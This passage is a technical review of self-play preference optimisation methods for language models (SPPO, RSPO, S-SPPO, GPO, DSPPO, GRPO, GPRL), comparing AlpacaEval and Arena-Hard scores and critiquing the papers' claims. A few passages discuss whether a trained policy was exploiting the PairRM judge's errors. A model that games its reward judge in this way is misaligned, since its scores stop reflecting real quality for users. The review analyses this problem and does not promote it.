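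RSPO scored well above SPPO after three rounds, with PairRM as the judge for both. Self-BLEU measures the overlap in wording among several answers to the same prompt, so a lower value means more variety. Tang and colleagues computed it from the first 200 tokens of 16 answers to each AlpacaEval prompt.

| Starting model and penalty | LC win rate | Average length | Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, none (SPPO) | 28.53 | 2,163 | 0.758 |
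| Mistral-7B, reverse KL | 34.21 | – | 0.691 |
| Mistral-7B, forward and reverse KL | 35.44 | 2,286 | 0.714 |
| Mistral-7B, χ² | 29.97 | – | 0.739 |
| Llama-3-8B, none (SPPO) | 38.77 | 2,066 | – |
| Llama-3-8B, reverse KL | 43.66 | 2,504 | – |
| Llama-3-8B, forward and reverse KL | 41.84 | 2,465 | – |
| Llama-3-8B, forward KL | 36.64 | 1,948 | – |

The best gains are 6.9 points for Mistral-7B (about three standard errors) and 4.9 points for Llama-3-8B (about two). Tuning probably inflates these gains somewhat, because Tang and colleagues compared several penalties and weights by their AlpacaEval scores. Lowering the forward KL weight from 0.1 to 0.01 in the best Mistral-7B setting cut the score to 32.24.

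On Mistral-7B, answers became longer as the weight of the reverse KL or χ² penalty increased. This is odd because the penalty pulls the model towards the starting model, whose answers are shorter than SPPO's. Forward KL shortened answers but also lowered the win rate. On Llama-3-8B, the version with reverse KL produced answers 21% longer than SPPO's.

Variety increased most with reverse KL, which usually narrows a policy. Tang and colleagues suggest that the reference model already gives several distinct kinds of answer, and that staying close to it preserves them. SPPO's Self-BLEU barely changed, from 0.751 after round one to 0.758 after round three, so there was little sign of collapse in the rounds measured.

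The third model is Gemma-2-2B-IT according to the results, though the abstract calls it "Gemma-2B". It is a different model from the nine-billion-parameter Gemma-2 that Wu and colleagues released. RSPO raised its score from 50.54 to 51.83, a difference within the sampling error. Both scores are more than ten points above SPPO's result on Llama-3-8B, which is surprising for so small a model. Tang and colleagues do not give its score before training.

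RSPO's lead over SPPO is weak evidence about the later decline, because it appears before the decline begins. Mistral-7B trained with the mixed penalty scored slightly below the SPPO version after round one, one point above it after round two and seven points above it after round three. Tang and colleagues provide more relevant evidence. They compared scores across rounds and report that reverse KL reduced the decline.

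The results under PairRM itself fit less well with the diagnosis that SPPO was exploiting PairRM's errors by round three and that RSPO stopped this. If that were right, RSPO should have gained with other judges while losing ground with PairRM. But the RSPO model beat the SPPO model 57% of the time under PairRM, and their average scores from ArmoRM, a much stronger reward model, were almost the same (0.719 for RSPO and 0.716 for SPPO). At round three, RSPO seems to have optimised PairRM's preferences more successfully than SPPO did, rather than resisted them.

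### S-SPPO and answers that mean the same

Chen and colleagues blame a different fault in the judge, its confident preference between two answers that mean the same thing. SPPO would then convert an arbitrary preference into a large target. Their method, Semantic-Calibrated Self-Play Preference Optimization (S-SPPO), reduces the targets for similar answers.

Chen and colleagues measured similarity with a small text encoder (23 million parameters) that turns each answer into a vector. The similarity S is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, with negative values set to zero. They plotted S for the winner and loser that SPPO trains on, and found win rates far from one half even when S was above 0.9. They saw the same pattern with two other encoders.

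The plot shows that PairRM is confident about similar answers, but it doesn't show that PairRM is wrong about them. One incorrect number can make an answer worse without changing its vector much, and Chen and colleagues note that a single negation can reverse a meaning. The pairs are also the best and worst of five answers according to PairRM, which favours large differences in win rate. Human judgements of the most similar pairs would show whether PairRM's confidence is justified, but the paper doesn't include any.

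S-SPPO replaces each estimated win rate w with

w_cal = 1/2 + (1 − S) · (w − 1/2).

Suppose the winner has a win rate of 0.9 and a similarity of 0.95 to the loser. The new win rate is 0.5 + 0.05 · 0.4 = 0.52, and with η = 1000 the winner's target falls from +400 to +20. The general rule uses an answer's average similarity to the other samples. To save computation, Chen and colleagues used only the similarity between the winner and the loser, and applied it to both answers. The rule never reverses a preference, so a mistake by the encoder can only weaken the training signal.

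Shrinking all these targets might leave the policy unable to tell similar answers apart, so S-SPPO adds a second term to the loss:

λ · h(y_w) · h(y_l).

Here h is the policy's final hidden state for an answer, scaled to length one, and y_w and y_l are the winning and losing answers. The dot product of the two vectors is largest when they point the same way, so reducing it pushes them apart. Chen and colleagues set λ to 1. The term may have little influence, because it can never exceed 1, while a single answer that misses its target by 100 adds 10,000 to the squared loss.

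Chen and colleagues prove that shrinking each pairwise probability keeps the game constant-sum, because the similarity of two answers does not depend on their order. The proof does not cover the rule they trained with, which shrinks win rates after averaging. Shrinking can also change the equilibrium. In the three-answer cycle, suppose A and B have a similarity of 0.95 and C resembles neither. A's win rate over B then falls from 90% to 52%, and the equilibrium moves from equal thirds to about 49% A, 49% B and 2% C. Whether this is an improvement depends on whether the original 90% was an error.

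### S-SPPO's scores under the same judge

S-SPPO's headline results on Llama-3-8B are a raw win rate of 52.19% and an LC win rate of 47.46%. Both come from the newer version of the AlpacaEval judge, which also gives SPPO higher scores than the older version does. The table compares LC win rates after three rounds under both versions.

| Starting model and judge version | SPPO | S-SPPO | SPPO length | S-SPPO length |
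|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, original | 28.53 | 30.84 | 2,163 | 2,326 |
| Llama-3-8B, original | 38.77 | 40.95 | 2,066 | 2,287 |
| Mistral-7B, newer | 34.90 | 36.13 | 2,294 | 2,326 |
| Llama-3-8B, newer | 44.79 | 47.46 | 2,128 | 2,287 |

S-SPPO's gains range from 1.2 to 2.7 points, about one standard error or less. It scores higher in every comparison, so it may well be slightly better, but the evidence is weak. Its answers are also longer in every comparison, by up to 11%. Chen and colleagues write that the method doubled Mistral-7B's LC win rate from 14.72% to 30.84%, but 14.72% is the starting model's raw win rate. Its LC win rate was 17.11%.

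They tested the two parts of the method separately on Llama-3-8B, using the newer version of the judge. Shrinking the win rates alone gave 46.16%, pushing the hidden states apart alone gave 45.20%, and doing both gave 47.46%, against a baseline of 44.79%. The paper calls both parts essential, but the differences are too small to establish that. The baseline is the score of the SPPO model that Wu and colleagues released, not of a new run with both parts switched off, so some of the gain could come from other differences in training.

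S-SPPO adds little time or memory and appears harmless. The encoder adds about five seconds to a 66-minute round, and the hidden-state term raises peak memory from 67.0 to 72.8 gigabytes. On GSM8K, the final Llama-3-8B model scored 78.9%, against 78.2% for SPPO. Changing the encoder moved the final LC win rate by less than one percentage point.

### Does either paper isolate the cause?

The two diagnoses predict different patterns. If distance from the reference model causes the trouble, the trouble should grow from round to round. PairRM's confident verdicts on similar answers, however, could do damage from the first round, before the policy has moved. The two causes could also be connected, because a policy that loses variety produces more pairs of similar answers for PairRM to judge. SPPO's Self-BLEU stayed nearly constant over three rounds, which gives little support for this connection,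 and Tang and colleagues did not publish Self-BLEU for later rounds.

Only Tang and colleagues observed a clear decline. Chen and colleagues stopped after three rounds. The "collapse" they set out to fix is a 1.2-point drop in SPPO's Arena-Hard score, which is within the sampling error. S-SPPO rose from 30.0 to 31.5 on the same test, which is also too small a change to show that it fixes the problem. Nobody has yet published a nine-round run of S-SPPO.

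Even if S-SPPO helps, the gain may not come from reducing overconfidence. Multiplying a target by 1 − S has the same effect as a smaller step size for that prompt. It also changes the relative weight of prompts, since a pair with a similarity of 0.5 keeps ten times as much of its target as a pair at 0.95. A control run could test this by shuffling the similarities among prompts. If the scores stayed the same, the benefit would come from smaller targets in general.

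Training less on similar pairs may also help when the judge is right about them. Lowering the loser's probability can also lower the winner's, and Razin and colleagues traced this effect to pairs with similar internal representations. S-SPPO reduces the weight of similar pairs and pushes their representations apart, so it might work by limiting this effect, although its encoder measures similarity differently from how Razin and colleagues did.

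RSPO's controls have a similar gap. A penalty that pulls the policy back towards μ also limits the total movement, as does a smaller η or an earlier stop. Comparing RSPO with SPPO runs that had moved equally far from the starting model would show whether the direction of the pull matters. The paper's synthetic example cannot show this, because it places the reference point and the faulty judge's equilibrium on opposite sides of the true equilibrium, so a pull of the right strength towards the reference is bound to help.

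### Training against uncertain preferences

Both methods assume that PairRM is wrong in a particular way. *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty* (Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a policy to do well under the worst plausible version of the judge. An opponent chooses the competing answers and also alters the preference probabilities. The KL divergence between the altered and original probabilities can be at most ρ.

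In one experiment, they used PairRM to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts. Three large language models not used in training compared its summaries with those of a model trained by Nash-MD. The robust model won between 57.7% and 73.2% of comparisons in five of six tests and tied in the sixth. This suggests that allowing for errors in PairRM can produce answers that other judges also prefer. But the experiment did not include SPPO or track scores over successive rounds, so it does not test the decline that Tang and colleagues found.

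The method also seems poorly suited to the fault that Chen and colleagues describe, because overturning a confident preference uses much more of the budget than overturning a narrow one. Ahmed and colleagues compared summaries of the same post from three related models and found that PairRM's relative scores averaged about 3 in size, which corresponds to a win probability of 95%. Reducing one such preference to a tie uses about 0.86 of budget. The largest budget in the experiment averaged 0.05 per comparison, enough to do this for about one confident preference in seventeen.

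The same comparison includes a rare measurement of how often PairRM's preferences form cycles. Among 1,000 sets of three summaries, 1.4% were cyclic, compared with the 25% expected if coin flips decided each preference. On this task at least, PairRM produces confident preferences much more often than the cycles that motivated SPPO.

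## What changes with another preference model or with fresh samples at every step?

PairRM can produce cyclic preferences, but none of the SPPO experiments so far compared it with a similar judge that cannot. In 2025, Zhang and colleagues trained two kinds of judge on the same 80,000 or so comparisons, one that gives each answer a single score and one that can represent cycles, and ran SPPO with each.

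### Answers as vectors

The second judge, the General Preference Model, takes a prompt and one answer and returns a vector, which is a short list of numbers. In the smallest version the vector has two numbers. If answer y has the vector (a, b) and answer y′ has (a′, b′), the preference score is

s(y ≻ y′) = a·b′ − b·a′.

Applying σ to the score gives the probability P that y beats y′, so the score is the log-odds, log(P/(1 − P)). Larger versions use k pairs of numbers. They compute this product for each pair, multiply it by a weight that depends on the prompt, and add the results.

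Swapping the two answers flips the sign of the score, a property called skew-symmetry. The probabilities that each answer beats the other therefore always add up to one, which PairRM does not guarantee. The model also takes less compute to run because each pass handles only one answer. Five answers need five passes, while PairRM needs ten or 20. Multiplying the vectors afterwards adds almost no computation.

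The score is the product of the two vectors' lengths and the sine of the anticlockwise angle from the first to the second. An answer beats every answer less than half a turn ahead of it. Placing A at 0°, B at 120° and C at 240° encodes the three-answer cycle. Each answer is 120° behind the one it beats, and the sine of 120° is 0.87. A probability of 0.9 needs a score of log 9, or 2.20, so each vector needs a length of about 1.59. In the trained model, the lengths are fixed at one and the prompt's weight sets the scale.

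Bradley–Terry is the special case in which b equals the same constant c for every answer. The score is then c·(a − a′), a difference between two numbers. The vectors all end on a straight line that misses the origin, so they span less than half a turn and the preferences cannot form a cycle.

Zhang and colleagues prove that vectors of 2n numbers can represent any table of scores for n answers. Their trained models used vectors of two to eight numbers, so they could represent some, but not all, cycles among many answers. On test sets of artificial cycles, the general judge got every comparison right, while the scalar judges got 50% to 63% right. Most of the scalar judges came close to 67%, the highest score any ranking can get on a three-answer cycle.

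The general judge also did better on *RewardBench*, by 7.4 points with a 2-billion-parameter model and 1.3 points with an 8-billion-parameter one. These gains shrank to 1.2 and 0.7 points when *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* retrained both kinds of judge. The gains are not evidence of cyclic preferences, because *RewardBench* tests which of two answers is better, and a single score per answer can always express that.

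### Log-odds in place of win rates

Zhang and colleagues also changed the SPPO loss. Their General Preference Optimization (GPO) keeps the rounds and the squared error but replaces the win rate with the average score ŝ against the K sampled answers:

Loss(π) = average of [log(π(y) / π_t(y)) − η · ŝ(y ≻ π_t)]².

The exact update would also subtract log Z, which GPO sets to zero. This zero corresponds to SPPO's η/2, since a policy's average score against itself is zero, just as its average win rate against itself is one half. Zhang and colleagues justify the choice by noting that scores are close to zero near equilibrium, but that gives little support for using it in the early rounds.

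The change matters most when the preference model is very confident. Raising a probability from 0.99 to 0.999 adds 0.009 to a win rate but 2.3 to the log-odds. Suppose one answer beats each of four others with probability 0.6, and another beats one opponent with probability 0.999 but loses narrowly to the other three, with a win probability of 0.45 against each. SPPO gives the first answer a slightly higher target, whereas GPO gives the second a target about four times as high as the first's.

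GPO therefore plays a different game, in which the size of a victory counts. If C beats A with probability 0.99 instead of 0.9 in the three-answer cycle, B, the answer that beats C, has a 38% share of SPPO's equilibrium and a 51% share of GPO's. At 0.999, B's share is still 38% under SPPO but rises to 61% under GPO. A judge that is overconfident about some pairs would therefore distort GPO's equilibrium much more than SPPO's.

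With a Bradley–Terry judge, GPO has no connection to win rates, whereas the best argument for SPPO was that it optimises them directly. The average score becomes r(y) minus the average reward of the sampled answers, so GPO maximises reward, with a reference model that changes every round. In the earlier example with weak, middling and strong answers, it would choose the mixture that raters like less, as RLHF does.

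GPO has a convergence theorem like SPPO's, with the same 1/√T rate for the averaged policy, if the scores are bounded. One line of the printed proof converts incorrectly between two scales, which leaves a gap that never shrinks. The correct conversion gives the stated result.

### Scalar against general judges

The table gives AlpacaEval 2.0 results for Llama-3-8B after three rounds. The starting model had an LC win rate of 23.07%.

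| Method and judge size | LC win rate, scalar | LC win rate, general | Raw win rate, scalar | Raw win rate, general | Length, scalar | Length, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO, 2B | 40.01 | 36.06 | 42.12 | 45.61 | 2,136 | 2,498 |
| SPPO, 8B | 42.55 | 39.45 | 40.92 | 41.64 | 1,948 | 2,385 |
| GPO, 2B | 42.21 | 37.74 | 44.20 | 48.25 | 2,151 | 2,582 |
| GPO, 8B | 40.37 | 38.98 | 38.56 | 41.54 | 1,969 | 3,249 |

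In *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) print results for their own method next to figures that all match the 2025 paper, so those figures were copied, not replicated. Both papers label the lengths as tokens, but the unit is almost certainly characters, because Wu and colleagues measured 1,899 characters for the same starting model.

Training with the scalar judge gives the higher LC win rate in all four rows, while training with the general judge gives the higher raw win rate and answers that are 17% to 65% longer. Zhang and colleagues claim better performance for the general judge based on the raw win rates, and suggest that it rewards answers that cover more aspects of a prompt. They may be right, but the LC win rate was designed to correct for length and agrees better with human votes. With GPT-4o-mini as a second AlpacaEval judge, training with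 the scalar judge also gave the higher LC win rate in every row.

Each LC gap is less than two standard errors, so the scalar judge's lead may be due to chance. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* found almost no difference in its SPPO runs. With 2B judges, the LC win rate was 40.08% for the scalar judge and 40.25% for the general one; with 8B judges, the rates were 40.56% and 41.14%. Together, the two sets of runs provide no evidence that SPPO benefits from a judge that can represent cyclic preferences.

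This weakens the practical case against Bradley–Terry, since SPPO works at least as well with the kind of judge it was meant to replace. However, AlpacaEval compares every model with the same GPT-4 Turbo answers, so it does not measure whether a model is hard to exploit, which is the main benefit of an equilibrium. Measuring exploitability would be a fairer test, but neither paper did.

GPO's LC win rate is about two points higher than SPPO's with the 2B judges and 0.5 to 2.2 points lower with the 8B judges. These results do not favour GPO over SPPO, although Zhang and colleagues describe GPO as consistently better.

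### Separating the ranking from the cycles

*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (ICML 2026) combines both judges in one network, the Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model (HRC). Its score is the sum of a ranked part and a cyclic part:

s(y ≻ y′) = [r(y) − r(y′)] + s_C(y ≻ y′).

Any skew-symmetric table of scores splits in this way. An answer's r is its average score against all the answers, including itself, and the cyclic part is what remains. In the three-answer cycle every average is zero, so the whole table is cyclic. If we add an answer D that beats each of the other three 90% of the time, D's average is 1.65 and the others' are −0.55. The difference of 2.20 equals log 9, which is D's score against each of them, so the ranked part accounts for all of D's lead and the cyclic part is still the original cycle.

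A general judge with two numbers per answer cannot represent this mixture, because the three vectors in the cycle surround the origin, while everything D beats must lie on one side of the line through D and the origin. Four numbers per answer are enough. The paper also states that, for any fixed vector length, some cycle rules out a dominant answer. Its proof does not establish this, because it uses the same cycle, apart from scale, that the paper's own four-number construction handles.

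The second part of the split is purely cyclic only if the vectors average to zero over the answers. In the trained HRC judge that the paper checked, they averaged about (0.13, −0.51), so the "cyclic" part also contained some of the ranking.

Dynamic Self-Play Preference Optimization (DSPPO) runs SPPO with a judge that changes from round to round. In round t the score is

s_t = (1 + λ/√t) · (ranked part) + (1 − λ/√t) · (cyclic part).

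With the default λ = 1, the cyclic part has weight zero in the first round, 0.29 in the second and 0.42 in the third. The first round is therefore ordinary SPPO with a scalar judge whose scores are doubled. This schedule is meant to teach general quality first and finer trade-offs later.

DSPPO's theorem extends SPPO's to a changing judge. If the largest error in the scores, averaged over the rounds, shrinks as 1/√T, the averaged policy still approaches the final judge's equilibrium at that rate. The proof adds one term to the earlier bound. An error in the scores changes a win rate by at most a quarter as much, because the slope of σ is never more than 1/4. For three rounds with λ = 1, the extra term is 0.19 times the largest combined size of the two parts. The term reaches one half, the highest possible exploitability, when that size is about 2.6, so this theorem also guarantees almost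 nothing for the trained models.

The scores below are for the third round. GPT-4o-mini judged the AlpacaEval answers, so these LC win rates are not comparable with those in the previous table. Before training, the LC win rate was 33.13% and the Arena-Hard v0.1 score was 29.9.

| Judge and method | LC win rate, 2B judge | LC win rate, 8B judge | Arena-Hard, 2B judge | Arena-Hard, 8B judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
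| Scalar, SPPO | 40.08 | 40.56 | 40.9 | 43.7 |
| General, SPPO | 40.25 | 41.14 | 42.1 | 41.2 |
| HRC, SPPO | 43.00 | 40.62 | 43.6 | 44.6 |
| HRC, DSPPO | 44.75 | 41.90 | 46.8 | 44.7 |

With the 2B preference model, DSPPO beats scalar SPPO by 4.7 points on AlpacaEval and 5.9 on Arena-Hard, and each lead is about two standard errors or slightly more. With the 8B preference model, the leads shrink to 1.3 and 1.0 points. The changing schedule alone adds 0.1 to 3.2 points over SPPO with the same HRC preference model. Two other GPT judges ranked the 8B models in the same order, but re-judging the same answers does not remove the chance variation between training runs or prompts.

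Tests of other values of λ cast doubt on the explanation. With λ = −2, the ranked part has a negative weight in all three rounds, so a higher r counts against an answer. The LC win rate rose from 33.13% to 37.27%, compared with 41.90% for λ = 1. If the ranked part held the general quality of answers, training against it should have made the model worse. The cyclic part must also hold a good deal of that quality, as its off-centre vectors suggest.

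### A more accurate judge

These experiments also help separate a judge's accuracy from its ability to express cyclic preferences. The scalar judges here are far more accurate than PairRM. Zhang and colleagues measured 90.6% on *RewardBench* for their 8B scalar model, against PairRM's 59.2%.

On AlpacaEval, the better judge made little difference, with SPPO on Llama-3-8B reaching 42.55% with the 8B scalar judge and 38.77% with PairRM. On the more technical Arena-Hard, SPPO with scalar judges gained 11 to 14 points in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, while the models trained with PairRM stayed at about 30.

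The contrast is similar for Gemma-2-9B, which gained about two points on AlpacaEval with PairRM but 10.4 points, from 38.38% to 48.79%, with a scalar judge of only 2 billion parameters. DSPPO with HRC reached 52.20%. Neither comparison is well controlled, because the Gemma runs used a compressed version of the model and a different AlpacaEval judge, and the paper's tables are inconsistent about whether the other starting model was Llama-3 or Llama-3.1. Still, both fit the earlier explanation that PairRM's weakness on difficult prompts limited SPPO's gains.

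### Sampling at every step

SPPO samples new answers only once a round, whereas online reinforcement learning draws them from the current policy at every training step. The standard algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples a group of answers to a prompt and gives each one an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group average) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Training then raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of the others, with a small KL penalty for moving away from a fixed reference model. GRPO also clips large changes in probability, but the experiments below used each group for only one update, so clipping had essentially no effect.

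GRPO's update is close to SPPO's first step in each round, which weights every answer by its win rate minus one half. GRPO repeats such a step with fresh samples, so its data don't go out of date as SPPO's do later in the round. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of each prompt's rewards, which gives a prompt with nearly equal answers as much influence as one with a clear winner. In SPPO, nearly equal answers get small targets.

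Umer and colleagues ran GRPO on Llama-3-8B with a scalar judge and compared it with their own method, General Preference Reinforcement Learning (GPRL). The table gives the AlpacaEval 2.0 results with 8B judges.

| Method | Judge | LC win rate | Raw win rate | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO | Scalar | 42.55 | 40.92 | 1,948 |
| SPPO | General | 39.45 | 41.64 | 2,385 |
| GRPO | Scalar | 41.92 | 40.51 | 1,893 |
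| GPRL | General | 56.51 | 48.33 | 1,600 |

With a scalar judge, GRPO and SPPO are 0.6 points apart, so fresh samples alone made no visible difference. GRPO probably used more data. If each of its three passes covered the same 60,000 prompts as SPPO, with eight answers per prompt, it sampled 1.44 million answers, compared with SPPO's 300,000. The GRPO score comes from the third pass, after it had peaked. An appendix gives 43.18 for what seems to be the same method, but the comparison is the same with either value.

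### Where GPRL's gain comes from

GPRL samples like GRPO but uses the general judge differently. The judge's vectors have three pairs of numbers. GPRL computes a separate advantage for each pair, rescales the three advantages to the same spread within the group, and adds them up. This makes it harder for an answer that does extremely well on one dimension, such as length, to make up for poor results on the other two. A controller also tracks how much each dimension varies. If one begins to dominate, the controller lowers that dimension's weight and strengthens the KL penalty.

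The 14.6-point lead over GRPO is about six standard errors, so the choice of test prompts cannot explain it. Umer and colleagues report an LC win rate of 44.21% with one pair, 51.86% with two and 56.51% with three, with no further gain from more pairs. One pair is enough to encode the three-answer cycle, although they treat that version as equivalent to a Bradley–Terry reward. It beat the scalar judge by only 1.0 or 2.3 points, depending on which GRPO figure one uses, so the large gains came from adding dimensions and balancing them rather than from the ability to express a cycle.

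The balancing also makes a dimension that hardly affects the judge's overall preference count as much as one that decides it, so GPRL no longer optimises the judge's win rate, as a player in the preference game would. Using one common scale for all three dimensions instead lowered the score to 52.34% and lengthened the answers by about 500 characters.

Much of GPRL's advantage comes from its shorter answers. Its raw win rate of 48.33% is about the same as GPO's 48.25% with the 2B general judge, but GPO's answers were 61% longer. The 512-token limit on training answers may have encouraged brevity, but it cannot be the main reason, because GRPO's answers were longer than GPRL's even though Umer and colleagues say the two methods differ only in the reward.

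The evidence for the controller is less convincing. Without it, the score after three passes was 52.84%, or 3.7 points lower. But the controller acts only when its measure of drift exceeds 0.2, and drift in the run without it was 0.11 after three passes. Unless drift rose above 0.2 earlier and fell back, the controller would not have acted, and the 3.7 points reflect variation between training runs. In that case, every smaller difference in this section could also be due to such variation.

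In longer training, the score without the controller fell from 55.92% after two passes to 47.82% after five. By then drift had passed the threshold, and the run with the controller held steady at 56.47%. Every answer in these runs was fresh, so the decline that Tang and colleagues saw in SPPO's later rounds need not have come from out-of-date samples.

The gains are much smaller on other benchmarks. On WildBench, a test built from real user requests and scored from 0 to 100, GPRL reached 37.98, against 36.14 for SPPO with the scalar judge. On Arena-Hard v2, every method scored between 0.8% and 1.3%, too close to zero to distinguish them. Starting from Gemma-2-9B, GPRL reached an LC win rate of 74.31%. SimPO had reached 72.4% from the same model with answers sampled only once, so a high LC win rate does not require online training.

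### Mathematics and images

SPPO can also train models on problems with checkable answers. verl's *Recipe*, a community implementation in an open-source library for training language models, applies it to MATH, a set of competition problems. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score rose from 46.6 to 65.6 after 20 passes through the data.

A task like this has no cycles. If a correct answer always beats a wrong one and equal answers tie, an answer's win rate minus one half is

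(c − p) / 2,

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and p is the share of correct answers in the group. This is GRPO's advantage before the division by the standard deviation, halved. With such a judge, SPPO becomes a regression version of the usual method for training on mathematics.

The 19-point gain shows that SPPO can run for much longer than three rounds' worth of data on a task of this kind, but verl provides no comparison run to establish whether SPPO suits mathematics better than other methods. The scores come from the library's own evaluation, which may not match the official one, and part of the gain could come from the model learning the answer format this evaluation requires.

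In *Towards General Preference Alignment*, Hu, Bai and colleagues (2026) applied the preference game to image generation. They fine-tuned two Stable Diffusion models with a multiplicative-weights update that also pulls the policy towards a reference model. They considered the win rates too hard to estimate for images, so they trained on pairs with a logistic loss like DPO's instead of SPPO's loss.
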